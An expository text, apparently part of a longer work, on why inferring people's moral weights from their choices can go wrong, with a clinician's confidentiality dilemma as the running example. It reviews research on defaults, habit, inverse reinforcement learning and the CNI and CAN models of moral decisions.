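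The choice of procedure can also lead an observer to infer weights that describe nobody's concerns. Levine and colleagues give the example of ten tokens worth $1 each to one person and $2 each to another. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but a standard theory of bargaining predicts five each, which maximises the product of the two gains. An observer who assumes that the even split maximised a weighted sum of the gains would infer that the first person's dollars count exactly twice as much as the second's, because an even split is among the best choices only at that ratio. If the tokens were worth $4 each to the second person, the same bargaining procedure would still give five each, but the observer would infer a ratio of 4.

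Some evidence suggests that people judge by imagined agreement. Levine and colleagues describe an experiment about someone who can earn a large sum by painting a neighbour's house blue while the neighbour is out of reach. Participants' judgements fitted the view that taking the money is permissible if the neighbour gets a big enough share that they would have agreed, and fitted accounts based on rules or total welfare less well. However, the experiment tested judgements of an imaginary case and does not show how often people use each procedure when they have to act.

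### Telling preferences from irrationality

Defaults, satisficing and rules are three of many possible links between weights and choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without knowing the link. They call the link a "planner", a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. This is true because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return that policy.

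Cao and colleagues found that observing the person in a second environment helps when the choice rule is known, but it need not help when the planner is unknown. Not knowing the planner can also lead a helper to serve the person badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the helper does, its regret (the shortfall from the best achievable outcome) would be at least half of the largest possible under at least one possible reward function.

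Scientists usually deal with too many explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and argue that this preference would favour absurd explanations. For the clinician, they would include:

- The clinician wants nothing and follows a fixed script.
- The clinician's only desire is to do, at each moment, exactly what the clinician in fact does.
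- The clinician dislikes doing exactly those things, and always chooses the most disliked act.

Each needs little more than a description of the clinician's policy, whereas a realistic account must also identify which choices are mistakes. Every realistic account also has a counterpart of similar length with the opposite preferences. Changing the sign of β and of both weights in the clinician's choice rule leaves β × (w_H × h − w_C) unchanged, so the same record also fits a clinician who wants secrets exposed and relatives harmed, and who tends to choose the option they like least.

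The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the absurd explanations are simpler than the realistic one. Each absurd explanation contains the person's policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that generates that policy. That program might work by describing the person's real preferences and biases, in which case the realistic explanation could be the simplest. A critic could add that the argument would apply equally to physics, since someone could describe the universe as an empty starting point with a "law" that lists everything that ever happens. Yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless for finding physical laws.

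These are good objections to the claim about the absurd explanations, but they do less to answer the problem of opposite preferences. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, accepts that two physical theories with identical predictions are equally useful for prediction. But other people want to act on a person's preferences as well as make predictions from them. An assistant who believed the ordinary account of the clinician would help protect both patients and relatives, while one who believed the reversed account would try to harm them. The two accounts differ in length by a few symbols at most, and which is shorter may depend on the programming language.

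Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about the reward function or the planner, which no amount of observation can supply. They consider deriving these assumptions from resource rationality, the view that many apparent biases are efficient uses of limited thought in the environments where people evolved. They reject this approach because it would be extremely difficult in practice and would assume that people's goals are roughly those of evolution.

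For the clinician, it is enough to make two fairly modest assumptions, that β is positive and that the default does not depend on the level of harm. Most people would accept the first. The second is more doubtful, since a clinician may have a different reflex for fatal diseases, but without it the default could explain the whole record with no weights at all. People often agree about when someone is behaving irrationally, and Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people already share assumptions of this kind.

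### When the observer's model is wrong

Several groups have studied how much error a wrong model of the decision-maker causes, and whether the observer can learn a better one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues (2015), who inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, which requires a list of possible biases. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues instead trained a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's planning, whatever its biases were. They had to assume either that the demonstrator was close to optimal or that the observer knew the reward in some of the tasks. Learning the planner gave better results than assuming the wrong bias. But the network was only an approximate planner, and the resulting errors were larger than the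 gain.

To use the second assumption, an observer could first have clinicians play a game with a known score, under the same time pressure as on the ward, and see how their choices depart from the best ones. The observer would then have to assume that their choices depart in the same way when the stakes are moral, which is doubtful when the departure comes from a default learned in medical training.

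In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various systematic biases. An observer who treated the biases as random noise sometimes did worse than one who ignored the behavior and kept its initial guess. But an observer with the correct model of a bias could learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one.

The clinician's case shows how both results are possible. Suppose the observer knows that the ratio is either 2 or 6, and that the clinician always picks the act that seems better. At h = 1, a clinician with accurate beliefs stays silent with either ratio, so the observer learns nothing from the choice. A clinician who overestimates every harm threefold would speak with a ratio of 2 and stay silent with a ratio of 6, so an observer who knew about the exaggeration could tell which ratio was correct. An observer who did not know about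 it would take speech at h = 1 to mean a ratio of at most 1. The advantage depends on the case, because at h = 3 the clinician with accurate beliefs would speak only with a ratio of 2, while the exaggerating clinician would speak with either.

Models of people are never exactly right, so it matters how much their errors affect the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a very small error in the model can, in contrived cases, produce an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the reward error is at most proportional to the model error.

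Overlooking a small default can cause a large error in the inferred ratio. Suppose the observer overlooks a default of −0.1 in log-odds, which never changes the probability of speaking by more than about 2.5 percentage points. The inferred ratio is too high by 0.1 if β × w_H is 1, but by 10 if β × w_H is 0.01. The error stays small as long as the clinician's choices respond clearly to the amount of harm, which an observer can check from the slope of the line before relying on the ratio.

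β itself is another part of the model that observers often assume. Ghosal and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared a fixed value with values fitted to data for each way in which people express preferences, such as demonstrating a task or comparing two options. Overestimating β could badly distort the inferred reward. Fitting it improved the results even when people had systematic biases that the noisy choice rule leaves out. For the clinician, this suggests using one β for hurried decisions on the ward and another for answers to a questionnaire. But fitting β would not correct for an overlooked default. The line h − 3 fits the clinician's choices perfectly, and an observer who assumes that the default is a coin toss will still infer a ratio of 3.

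## How habit changes the inferred weights

So far, the clinician's default policy has stayed the same from case to case, but most people's defaults are shaped by their past choices. A clinician who has stayed silent in hundreds of cases may stay silent in the next one partly out of habit. An observer who attributes that silence entirely to concern for confidentiality will overestimate the weight the clinician gives to it, and the size of the error will depend on which cases the clinician saw earlier.

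### Two accounts of habit

Researchers explain habits in two ways, and both go back to the psychologist Edward Thorndike. His law of effect holds that people tend to repeat acts that led to reward. His less famous law of exercise holds that people tend to repeat past acts whether or not a reward followed. Legler, Cuevas Rivera and colleagues (2025) studied the law of exercise in an experiment, reported in *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task*.

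Model-free learning follows the law of effect, in that the learner stores a value for each act in each kind of situation and adjusts it after every result. Suppose a clinician's stored value for speaking starts at 0, and every disclosure leads to a complaint worth −2. If the value moves a fifth of the way towards each result, it falls to −0.4 after the first complaint, −0.72 after the second and about −1.8 after the tenth. The clinician now avoids speaking without thinking about complaints. A model-based clinician would instead predict the complaint each time and decide whether it mattered.

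In *Habits without values* (2019), Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig describe a computer model in which value-free habit follows the law of exercise, meaning that each act directly strengthens the tendency to repeat it, whatever the result. In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues simulated a choice between two acts. For 1,000 trials, act A brought a reward half the time and act B never did, and then the chances were reversed. The part of the model that tracks rewards soon favoured B, but the habit part still favoured A long after the reversal, until the model had chosen B fairly consistently.

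The habit part of the model counts every past act, including those chosen for good reasons, so a deliberate choice can become a habit if the same situation keeps coming up. Miller and colleagues also argue that model-free learning has been misclassified as habit. In the brain, model-free and model-based learning mostly use overlapping circuits, while habitual and goal-directed behavior depend on separate ones. They also cite studies that found more separation between the two kinds of learning, so the evidence is mixed.

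The accounts make different predictions about a clinician who has been silent for years:

| What happens | Value-free habit | Model-free learning | Model-based learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence keeps turning out badly | silence becomes more likely | silence becomes less likely | silence becomes less likely if the clinician now expects worse results |
| The clinician hears that disclosure no longer brings complaints | no immediate change | no immediate change | immediate change |
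| The clinician speaks several times and nobody complains | speaking becomes more likely | speaking becomes more likely | no further change if the clinician already believed the news |

### A habit in the clinician's choice rule

To add a value-free habit to the clinician's choice rule, let T be a trace of past acts that runs from −1 to 1. After each case, it moves a fifth of the way towards 1 if the clinician spoke, and a fifth of the way towards −1 if the clinician stayed silent. Starting from 0, one silence takes it to −0.2, two take it to −0.36 and ten take it to −0.89. The habit strength κ (kappa) determines how much the trace affects the next choice:

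log-odds of speaking = β × (w_H × h − w_C) + κ × T

Suppose β × w_C is 2, β × w_H is 1 and κ is 1. The true ratio of confidentiality to harm is then 2, and the log-odds are h − 2 + T. After a long run of silence they are close to h − 3, and after a long run of speaking they are close to h − 1:

| Recent past | Speaks at h = 1 | Speaks at h = 2 | Speaks at h = 3 | Speaks at h = 5 | Inferred ratio |
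|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long run of silence | 12% | 27% | 50% | 88% | 3 |
| No habit | 27% | 50% | 73% | 95% | 2 |
| Long run of speaking | 50% | 73% | 88% | 98% | 1 |

Two clinicians with identical weights could therefore appear to have very different ones because of their caseloads. One may work in a clinic where most test results matter little to relatives, and so stay silent nearly every time. The other may work where most results are serious. If an observer gave both the same few test cases, the first would seem to care three times as much about confidentiality as about a unit of harm, and the second would seem to weigh the two equally.

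A strong habit can make clinicians differ even when their caseloads are the same. At h = 2 the two duties balance, so the first few choices are close to a coin toss. The effect of an early run of silence tends to fade when κ = 1 but tends to grow when κ = 4, because each silence then makes the next one much more likely. When κ = 4, clinicians who faced only cases at h = 2 would mostly settle into near-constant silence or near-constant speaking, depending on chance at the start. They would appear to an observer to have firm and opposite priorities, even though they are indifferent between the two acts.

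### Exposing the habit

An observer who has the clinician's full record can correct for habit by calculating the trace from past acts and estimating κ along with the weights, but only if the trace varies. When a clinician has been silent for years, T is about −1 in every case, so the habit is as hard to separate from the weight of confidentiality as a fixed default is.

A varied record can also mislead. Suppose a supervisor who disapproved of disclosure ran the ward for six months. The clinician's silences would cluster in those months, and each would predict the next, even if the clinician had formed no habit and was only responding to the supervisor.

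An observer who can choose the order of the cases avoids this problem. If the harms rise slowly from 0 to 5, the clinician stays silent in the early cases and switches to speaking only when h is close to 3. If they fall slowly from 5 to 0, the clinician speaks in the early cases and switches to silence only when h is close to 1. Without a habit, both orders would give a switching point of 2. Contrast between cases could have the opposite effect to habit, because a harm of 2 may seem trivial after a series of grave cases, making the clinician more likely to stay silent. If both effects occur, they may partly cancel, and the observer would underestimate the habit.

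Long runs matter because one case has little effect. Speaking once moves T from 0 to 0.2, which raises the probability of speaking at h = 2 from 50 to only 55 per cent.

Once a habit has formed, the observer can also change what the act achieves. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) describes a classic experiment in which Adams trained rats to press a lever for food and then paired the food with illness, away from the lever. Moderately trained rats stopped pressing, but extensively trained rats carried on. Either account of habit can explain why they carried on. Pressing the lever had never been followed by illness, so neither a stored value nor a trace of past presses would have changed.

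Suppose all the clinician's patients now agree in advance that relatives may be told. The duty of confidentiality no longer applies, so the log-odds become h + T. A clinician without a habit would speak more often than not at any harm above zero. After a long run of silence, the log-odds are h − 1, so the clinician still tends towards silence until h reaches 1. This switching point is due to habit alone. Subtracting it from the earlier switching point of 3 gives the true ratio of 2.

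The observer has to look at the first few cases after the change, because each time the clinician speaks, the habit trace rises and the old habit of staying silent weakens. A fixed default, such as a hard-to-find disclosure form, would produce the same choices at first, but practice would not remove its effect.

This test works only if the clinician has taken in the change. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that researchers can mistake goal-directed acts for habits when an experiment fails to make the outcome worthless to participants. A clinician who doubts that the patients really consented would stay silent out of concern for confidentiality, and the observer would wrongly call the silence a habit.

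### How strong is repetition in people?

Some of the clearest evidence comes from experiments with no moral content. In *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* (Lai and Gershman, 2024), 200 people learned which of three keys to press for each of three images. The theory behind the experiment is that remembering a separate response for every situation is demanding, so people simplify, or "compress", their policies. Its choice rule has the same form as the rule with a default policy, except that the default is how often the person chooses each act across all situations.

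As the theory predicts, people favored keys they pressed often, even for images where another key was better. The bias was stronger under greater memory load and under time pressure. Models without a penalty for policy complexity could not explain the results.

Under this rule, a clinician who speaks in 27 per cent of all cases would have default log-odds of ln(0.27 / 0.73), or about −1, the same as the habit after a long run of silence in the earlier example. Lai and Gershman regard the bias as a sensible use of limited memory, so it need not be a mistake on the clinician's part, but an observer who reads it as a moral weight is still mistaken.

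Legler and colleagues tested whether people repeat whole sequences of actions. Seventy participants steered a character across a small grid, with six seconds to make four moves and collect a target number of points. The screen always showed a ready-made sequence of moves, which was close to the best choice in some of the 320 trials and clearly worse in others. A model that combined expected reward with a count of how often the person had used each sequence explained the choices best. The strength of the repetition bias varied a good deal between people.

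Some of this repetition may have been deliberate. Twenty-two participants said they used the ready-made sequence on purpose whenever its points were close enough to the target, and otherwise looked for something better. Legler and colleagues also say they did not set out to test how habits form.

Experiments on habit formation have had less success inducing habits in people than in rats. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) reports five failed attempts to make people more habitual by giving them more practice. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) reports three preregistered experiments in which a key press began to make rewards less likely. Participants with three days of training cut back on pressing as much as less-trained participants did. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (2019) notes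 that many studies, including some with rats, found that actions remained sensitive to their outcomes after extensive training.

These results are evidence against strong habits forming after a few days of pressing keys. They are weaker evidence about a clinician with twenty years of practice, and *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (2022) suggests that a measurable habit may take weeks or months of repetition. In that study, repetition made responses feel more automatic to participants but did not make them harder to change. The habit strength of 1 in the clinician's example is therefore only an illustration. An observer should estimate it for the person concerned and allow that it may be close to zero.

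### Learned aversion to harmful acts

The evidence on morality concerns model-free learning more than repetition. Miller and colleagues note that the psychologists Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett have both used model-free learning to explain moral judgement. On this view, people assign value to the outcomes they expect now, but also directly to some acts, based on how such acts turned out in the past. A child who pushes others sees them cry and gets punished, so the act of pushing a person acquires a lasting negative value.

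In *Models of morality*, Crockett (2013) uses this idea to explain why people are much less willing to push a large man off a footbridge to stop a trolley than to drop him through a trapdoor with a switch, although in both cases he dies and five others live. Predicting the consequences gives both actions the same value. But pushing people has usually led to bad outcomes in the past and flipping switches has not, so the stored value of pushing is lower.

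In her account, a third system responds reflexively to threats, usually by holding back. The values from the three systems add up, and the usual noisy choice rule turns the total into a probability. An observer who assumes that only consequences matter will therefore count the stored value and the reflex as part of the moral weights. The observer would infer a higher weight on the man's life from the push case than from the trapdoor case.

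Crockett also uses the reflex to explain why people object more to harm as a means than to harm as a side effect. She suggests that when people think through a decision, they reduce the weight of everything that follows from a bad outcome. Suppose each life counts as 1 and this "pruning" halves the weights it affects. When the man's death is a side effect of diverting the trolley, only his death is halved, and the act is worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. When his death is what stops the trolley, saving the five depends on it, so the whole sum of 5 − 1 is halved to 2. An observer who assumed no pruning would infer that his life counts as 0.5 in the first case and 3 in the second.

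Some evidence suggests that people are averse to harmful acts themselves. Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, cite research in which many people found it distressing to shoot someone with a fake gun, although they knew it would do no harm. Crockett points to reports that stress, which shifts people towards model-free learning, also makes them more likely to reject harmful acts whatever the benefits. These reports are weaker evidence, because the same effect would appear if stress made choices less precise and people rejected harm by default.

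Few people have pushed anyone off a bridge, so the stored value must come from somewhere other than direct experience. Crockett suggests that people also learn by watching others, being taught and imagining what would happen. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute. If imagined consequences can train the stored values, a judgement that responds to consequences could come from either system.

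### Learning to avoid harming others

Lockwood and colleagues tested directly whether people rely on stored values when someone else may be hurt. Each of the 36 participants in their analysis made up to 272 choices. In each round, they picked one of two images. Each image usually led to its own coloured zone, but about 30 per cent of the time it led to the other one. In the zone they made a second choice, which resulted in either an electric shock or no shock. The shocks were for the participant in some blocks and for a stranger in others. Each person later received a tenth of the shocks built up for them.

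The rare transitions distinguish the two kinds of learning. Suppose a participant picks the left image, lands by chance in the zone that usually follows the right image, and causes a shock. A model-free learner avoids the left image next time because a shock followed it, while a model-based learner picks the left image again because it usually leads away from the zone where the shock occurred.

Participants used a mix of model-free and model-based learning. On a scale from 0 (wholly model-free) to 1 (wholly model-based), the estimate was 0.55 when they might hurt themselves and 0.45 when they might hurt the stranger. Most of the difference came from rounds after a shock. Participants were more likely to abandon their first choice after a shock to the stranger than after a shock to themselves, even when that choice had not caused the shock. They used the structure of the task about as much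 in both cases and took about as long to decide, so carelessness about the stranger is an unlikely explanation.

The best model of participants' choices also included a simple value-free habit, a tendency to repeat the previous choice whatever its result. This tendency differed between self and stranger blocks when Lockwood and colleagues fitted them separately. But in the model that best explained the combined data, the tendency was held equal for both, and only the balance between model-free and model-based learning could differ.

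An observer who ignored learning and counted how often people gave up a choice after a shock could easily conclude that they minded the stranger's pain more than their own. In the fitted model, however, the difference comes from how they learned. The study shows that the kind of learning can depend on who might be harmed. But the participants never had to choose between the stranger's pain and anything else of value, so the study leaves open how much this affects choices between conflicting duties.

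Tahmasebi and colleagues came closer to a duty conflict in *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning* (2025), where they adapted the same kind of task to a trolley-type dilemma. In each of 125 rounds, participants could follow a moral rule, such as obeying authority, or weigh costs and benefits, for instance by saving the larger group. Each choice led to a common or a rare transition and then to a good or bad outcome. The results showed both model-based and model-free learning.

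Here people learn a value for a whole way of deciding, so one lucky outcome from following a rule could make someone more likely to follow a rule next time without changing how much they care about authority or lives. An observer who pooled the 125 choices would mistake the effect of past outcomes for a moral weight. The remedy is to record the outcome of each choice and estimate how strongly past outcomes predict the next choice.

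### When inverse reinforcement learning assumes a rational planner

Ordinary IRL treats every act as part of a plan to satisfy one set of goals. Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, simulated a decision-maker for whom this is false. A fast, automatic system gives a donut a reward of 1 and a kale smoothie 0. A slow, deliberate system gives the donut −1 and the kale 1. The slow system makes the choice, but departing from what the fast system favours has a cost, which equals the reward the fast system gives up multiplied by a number ψ (psi). The two snacks are then worth

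V(donut) = −1

V(kale) = 1 − ψ

so the decision-maker eats the donut whenever ψ is above 2. The fast system also discounts the future more heavily. If a reward one step later keeps 0.6 of its value for the fast system and 0.99 for the slow one, someone choosing a snack for the next step picks kale as long as ψ is below 2 × 0.99 / 0.6, or 3.3. With ψ at 3, the same person eats a donut today and orders kale for tomorrow.

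Peysakhovich then placed both snacks on a grid and set ψ to 5. The simulated decision-maker walked around the donut to reach the kale when it started from a far corner, but ate the donut when it started close to it. He gave an ordinary IRL algorithm 50 noisy paths and the correct discount rates. The algorithm inferred a positive reward for donuts because nothing else in its model could explain eating one. A helper relying on that result would offer the decision-maker a donut when it would be better off with nothing.

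His corrected algorithm estimates separate rewards for the two systems, and it correctly found that only the fast one favours donuts. This required the right assumption about whether the fast system anticipates later acts of self-control. The algorithm made the same mistake as ordinary IRL when it wrongly assumed that the fast system does not anticipate them, but it still ranked the snacks correctly when it made the opposite error. The calculations were also slow and prone to getting stuck on poor answers.

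The fast system in these simulations plans ahead for fixed rewards, so it is neither a value-free habit nor a model-free learner. Peysakhovich leaves learning and moral decisions to future work. He also assumes that the slow system's rewards are the person's true goals. That is easy to accept for snacks, but a clinician's immediate reluctance to betray a patient could be as much a part of their morality as their considered view.

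The simulations still suggest a test for moral choices. An observer could ask the clinician to decide today what to do about a result that arrives next month. If the clinician commits to speaking but stays silent when the result arrives, something other than stable weights is affecting one of the two choices. It could be habit or new information about the patient.

### Do people allow for habit in others?

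Gershman and colleagues tested whether people take habit into account when they infer each other's motives. In one experiment, 264 people watched a character walk home from work by the shortest route, either twice or eight times. Then a shorter route opened, and participants predicted which way the character would go.

After two repetitions, 94 per cent of people predicted the shortcut, and after eight, 86 per cent did. People therefore made some allowance for habit, but probably too little. Gershman and colleagues compare this with studies of virtual mazes, in which most people missed half of the shortcuts after nine repetitions.

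The researchers then showed participants that the character had kept to the old route and asked them why. In their explanations, 43 per cent of those who had seen two repetitions used words such as "habit", "usual" or "autopilot", as did 57 per cent of those who had seen eight. In a second experiment, which mentioned habit explicitly, 51 people estimated how likely a commuter was to miss the shortcut after 5 to 100 days. Their estimates rose with the number of days but levelled off at about a half.

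These experiments measured predictions and explanations, so they don't show directly what preferences people would infer. But to someone who expects others to act on plans, an obvious explanation for a person taking the old route is that they like it. The clinician's colleagues may make the same mistake when they treat years of routine silence as proof of a strong belief in confidentiality.

### Habit as a moral commitment

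The objection to discounting a default also applies to treating the habit as a distortion, as the analysis has done so far. If the habit expresses a moral commitment, a ratio of 3 describes the clinician better than a ratio of 2. Miller and colleagues' computer model gives this objection some support. If habits build up from deliberate choices, a clinician's silence today may reflect judgements made with great care years ago.

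*Habit and Identity* (2019) makes a related claim, that people connect a habit with their true self when it serves goals or values that matter to them. Participants rated 80 everyday behaviors for how habitual they were and how far they expressed the true self. Some participants also said which of ten values each behavior served, while others said only what time of day they did it. The researchers predicted that thinking about values would strengthen the link between the two ratings. Even a strong link would be limited evidence about moral weights, because people may come to identify with whatever they already do.

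The problem with the objection is that a trace records how often the clinician stayed silent, but not why. A clinician who rightly kept quiet in a thousand trivial cases will have a habit of silence that carries over to serious ones, where their own judgement would have favoured speaking. The habit therefore reflects the mix of cases they saw as much as their judgement.

Advance consent helps show whether a clinician's habit of silence expresses a commitment to confidentiality or merely repeats past acts. Once the patient has agreed to disclosure, speaking no longer breaks confidentiality, so a committed clinician should start speaking as soon as they understand this, while one who merely repeats past acts should stay silent for a while. Moving to a clinic where most results are serious provides another test. A habit that only repeats past acts would fade as the clinician spoke more often,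 whereas a commitment should survive, keeping the switching point near 3 even after many disclosures.

How the clinician responds to the habit is also evidence. A clinician who notices a routine silence at h = 2.5 and wishes they had spoken is treating it as a slip. If they defend the silence after time to reflect, or work to maintain the habit, the observer has a reason to include it in the weight. A defence offered afterwards may be a rationalisation, so deliberate efforts to maintain the habit are better evidence, especially when the clinician gives something up to make them.

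## Separating norms, consequences and reluctance to act

In most of the clinician's cases so far, keeping the confidence has also meant doing nothing, so a general reluctance to act can be mistaken for concern for confidentiality. Inaction is one of many possible default policies, but it is a particular problem because obeying the moral norm usually means doing nothing in the dilemmas psychologists use most.

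Someone who refuses to push a man off a footbridge to save five people from a trolley could be following a strong norm against killing, have little concern for the five, or want to stay out of it. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) describes a variant in which the man is about to fall in front of the trolley, which would kill him and save the five, and a bystander could save him by grabbing his arm. Someone who follows the norm would refuse to push him but would grab his arm, while someone who prefers inaction would do neither. Omission bias, the common tendency to judge harm caused by an act as worse than the same harm caused by a failure to act, can also lead people to do neither.

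The standard dilemmas also make some people look more principled than they are. People with strong psychopathic traits are more willing than others to sacrifice one person for five, probably because they mind harming people less, not because they care more about the greater good.

### Process dissociation

Conway and Gawronski took a first step towards separating these motives in 2013 with process dissociation, a method from memory research. It compares harmful acts that do more good than harm overall, like the standard sacrifice, with harmful acts that don't. Two scores follow from the answers:

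U = P(accept harm with a net benefit) − P(accept harm without one)

D = P(reject harm with a net benefit) / (1 − U)

The utilitarian score, U, measures how much consequences change a person's answers. The deontological score, D, measures how often the person rejects harm when consequences don't determine the answer. Someone who accepts 36 per cent of the beneficial harms and 16 per cent of the other harms has a U of 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.2 and a D of 0.64 / (1 − 0.2) = 0.8.

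These scores can distinguish a person who cares more about consequences from one who minds harm less. But every act in the set violates a norm, so following the norm always means doing nothing. A high D score could therefore reflect either respect for the norm or reluctance to act.

### The CNI model

In 2017, Gawronski and colleagues published the CNI model, named after consequences, norms and inaction. It adds dilemmas where a norm requires action. *To kill or not to kill*, a systematic review of measures of moral decision-making, explains that inaction needs its own measure because people may hold back to avoid involving themselves in events, whatever their moral inclinations.

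Each dilemma has four versions. In one dilemma, the participant runs a hospital in a developing country, where a student volunteer with an immune deficiency has caught a rare virus.

| Proposed act | Norm | Benefits of acting | Probability of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give her a drug that stops a virus deadly to children and the elderly, but kills her | forbids | above costs | p1 |
| The same, but the virus only causes stomach cramps | forbids | below costs | p2 |
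| Take her out of quarantine for treatment that will save her life, at the risk of spreading a virus that causes stomach cramps | requires | above costs | p3 |
| The same, but the virus is deadly to children and the elderly | requires | below costs | p4 |

The model represents the answers as a tree with three branching points:

1. With probability C, consequences determine the answer, and the person acts only if the benefits are above the costs.
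2. Otherwise, with probability N, the norm determines the answer, and the person acts only if the norm requires it.
3. If neither determines the answer, the person does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I. An I of 0.5 means no preference either way.

Adding up the branches that end in action gives the equations that Liu and Liao (2021), in *CAN Algorithm*, set out:

p1 = C + (1 − C) × (1 − N) × (1 − I)

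p2 = (1 − C) × (1 − N) × (1 − I)

p3 = C + (1 − C) × N + (1 − C) × (1 − N) × (1 − I)

p4 = (1 − C) × N + (1 − C) × (1 − N) × (1 − I)

Suppose C is 0.2 and N is 0.5. Consequences then determine 20 per cent of the answers, and 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent are determined by neither consequences nor norms. If I is 0.6, the person acts in 40 per cent of those remaining cases, or 16 per cent of all cases, and so accepts the standard sacrifice 20 + 16 = 36 per cent of the time. If I rises to 0.9, the 16 per cent falls to 4 and acceptance falls to 24 per cent, although the person is as sensitive to norms and consequences as before.

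A change in N or C alone could also lower acceptance to 24 per cent. The other three versions show which of them changed:

| | p1 (standard sacrifice) | p2 | p3 | p4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 0.2, N = 0.5, I = 0.6 | 36% | 16% | 76% | 56% |
| I rises to 0.9 | 24% | 4% | 64% | 44% |
| N rises to 0.875 | 24% | 4% | 94% | 74% |
| C falls to 0.05 | 24% | 19% | 72% | 67% |

Process dissociation uses only p1 and p2, which take the same values after the rise in I as after the rise in N, so D goes from 0.8 to 0.95 in both cases. Only p3 differs, because a stronger norm makes the person more willing to get the student treated, while greater reluctance to act makes them less willing.

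To recover the parameters from the answers, an observer can reverse the equations:

C = p1 − p2

N = (p3 − p1) / (1 − C)

I = 1 − p2 / [(1 − C) × (1 − N)]

In practice, researchers fit the three parameters to all four frequencies at once. This also tests the model, because it implies that p1 − p2 equals p3 − p4, which may not hold in the data.

### What the studies found

Gawronski and Ng reviewed 67 studies with 16,532 participants. Where they had enough studies of the same question, they pooled the results as correlations, where 0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. In the table, "n.s." means not statistically significant.

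| | Consequences (C) | Norms (N) | Inaction (I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger psychopathic traits | −0.15 | −0.45 | −0.16 |
| Women compared with men | 0.08 (n.s.) | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Deciding what to do, compared with judging what is acceptable | 0.01 (n.s.) | −0.15 | 0.22 |
| More cognitive reflection | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.00 (n.s.) |

The first row supports the suspicion about psychopathy. People with stronger psychopathic traits accept the sacrifice mainly because norms affect them less, and they are, if anything, less sensitive to consequences. The estimated gender difference in sensitivity to norms is large but imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.76.

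The third row matters more for inferring weights from choices. When people say what they would do, rather than whether an act is acceptable, norms influence them less and they are more reluctant to act. In the standard sacrifice case, these two changes push answers in opposite directions, so a researcher who used only that case might find no difference between judging and deciding.

Several effects that researchers had attributed to moral thinking turned out to be partly or wholly effects on inaction:

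- **Mental load.** Earlier work suggested that distracting people interferes with weighing costs and benefits. In two experiments with 388 Americans, load raised I and left C and N unchanged.
- **Stress.** Researchers had explained stressed people's refusals by a stronger emotional reaction to causing harm. Chronic stress was associated only with a higher I. Acute stress raised I and N, though in a study of only 78 students.
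- **Intentions.** Australian students judged acts by people with good or selfish motives. The researcher expected bad motives to affect all three parameters, but they affected only I.

Happy music lowered sensitivity to norms (N), and saying that an outcome "might" rather than "will" happen lowered sensitivity to consequences (C). Time pressure also lowered C in one German study, so the results for mental load don't rule out that hurry affects how people weigh consequences.

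The results on reflection fit poorly with Greene's theory, in which slow reasoning favours consequences and emotion favours norms. Reflection increased sensitivity to both, with a slightly larger increase for norms. In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2024) asked some people to think about reasons for their answers and others to rely on intuition. In the first experiment, those who thought about reasons were clearly more sensitive to norms (N), by about half a standard deviation, but the groups did not clearly differ in sensitivity to consequences (C).

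A preference for inaction is common but not universal. In *More utilitarian judgment in Internet addiction?* (Lu, Xie and colleagues, 2022), the participants as a whole had an I of 0.45, which means they slightly preferred to act. An observer therefore can't correct for a preference for inaction by subtracting the same amount from everyone.

### Everyday dilemmas and the CAN algorithm

Liu and Liao object to the order of the tree, in which norms matter only when consequences have not already determined the answer. They argue that someone who considered one thing at a time would never feel torn between the two. Their alternative, the CAN algorithm (consequences, action, norms), uses simple averages:

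C = (p1 − p2 + p3 − p4) / 2

N = (p3 − p1 + p4 − p2) / 2

A = (p1 + p2 + p3 + p4) / 4

In the worked example, these give C = 0.2 and N = 0.4 whether I is 0.6 or 0.9. The overall tendency to act, A, falls from 0.46 to 0.34 as I increases.

In *Dissociating the Multiple Psychological Processes in Everyday Moral Decision-Making*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the same averages to conflicts between helping others and helping oneself. Their scenarios included a stranger smoking in a restaurant and a friend who wants someone to look after a pet. Each scenario had four versions, in which the proposed behavior was good or bad for the participant and good or bad for others. The averages therefore measure an altruistic tendency, an egoistic tendency and an overall tendency to accept the proposed behavior.

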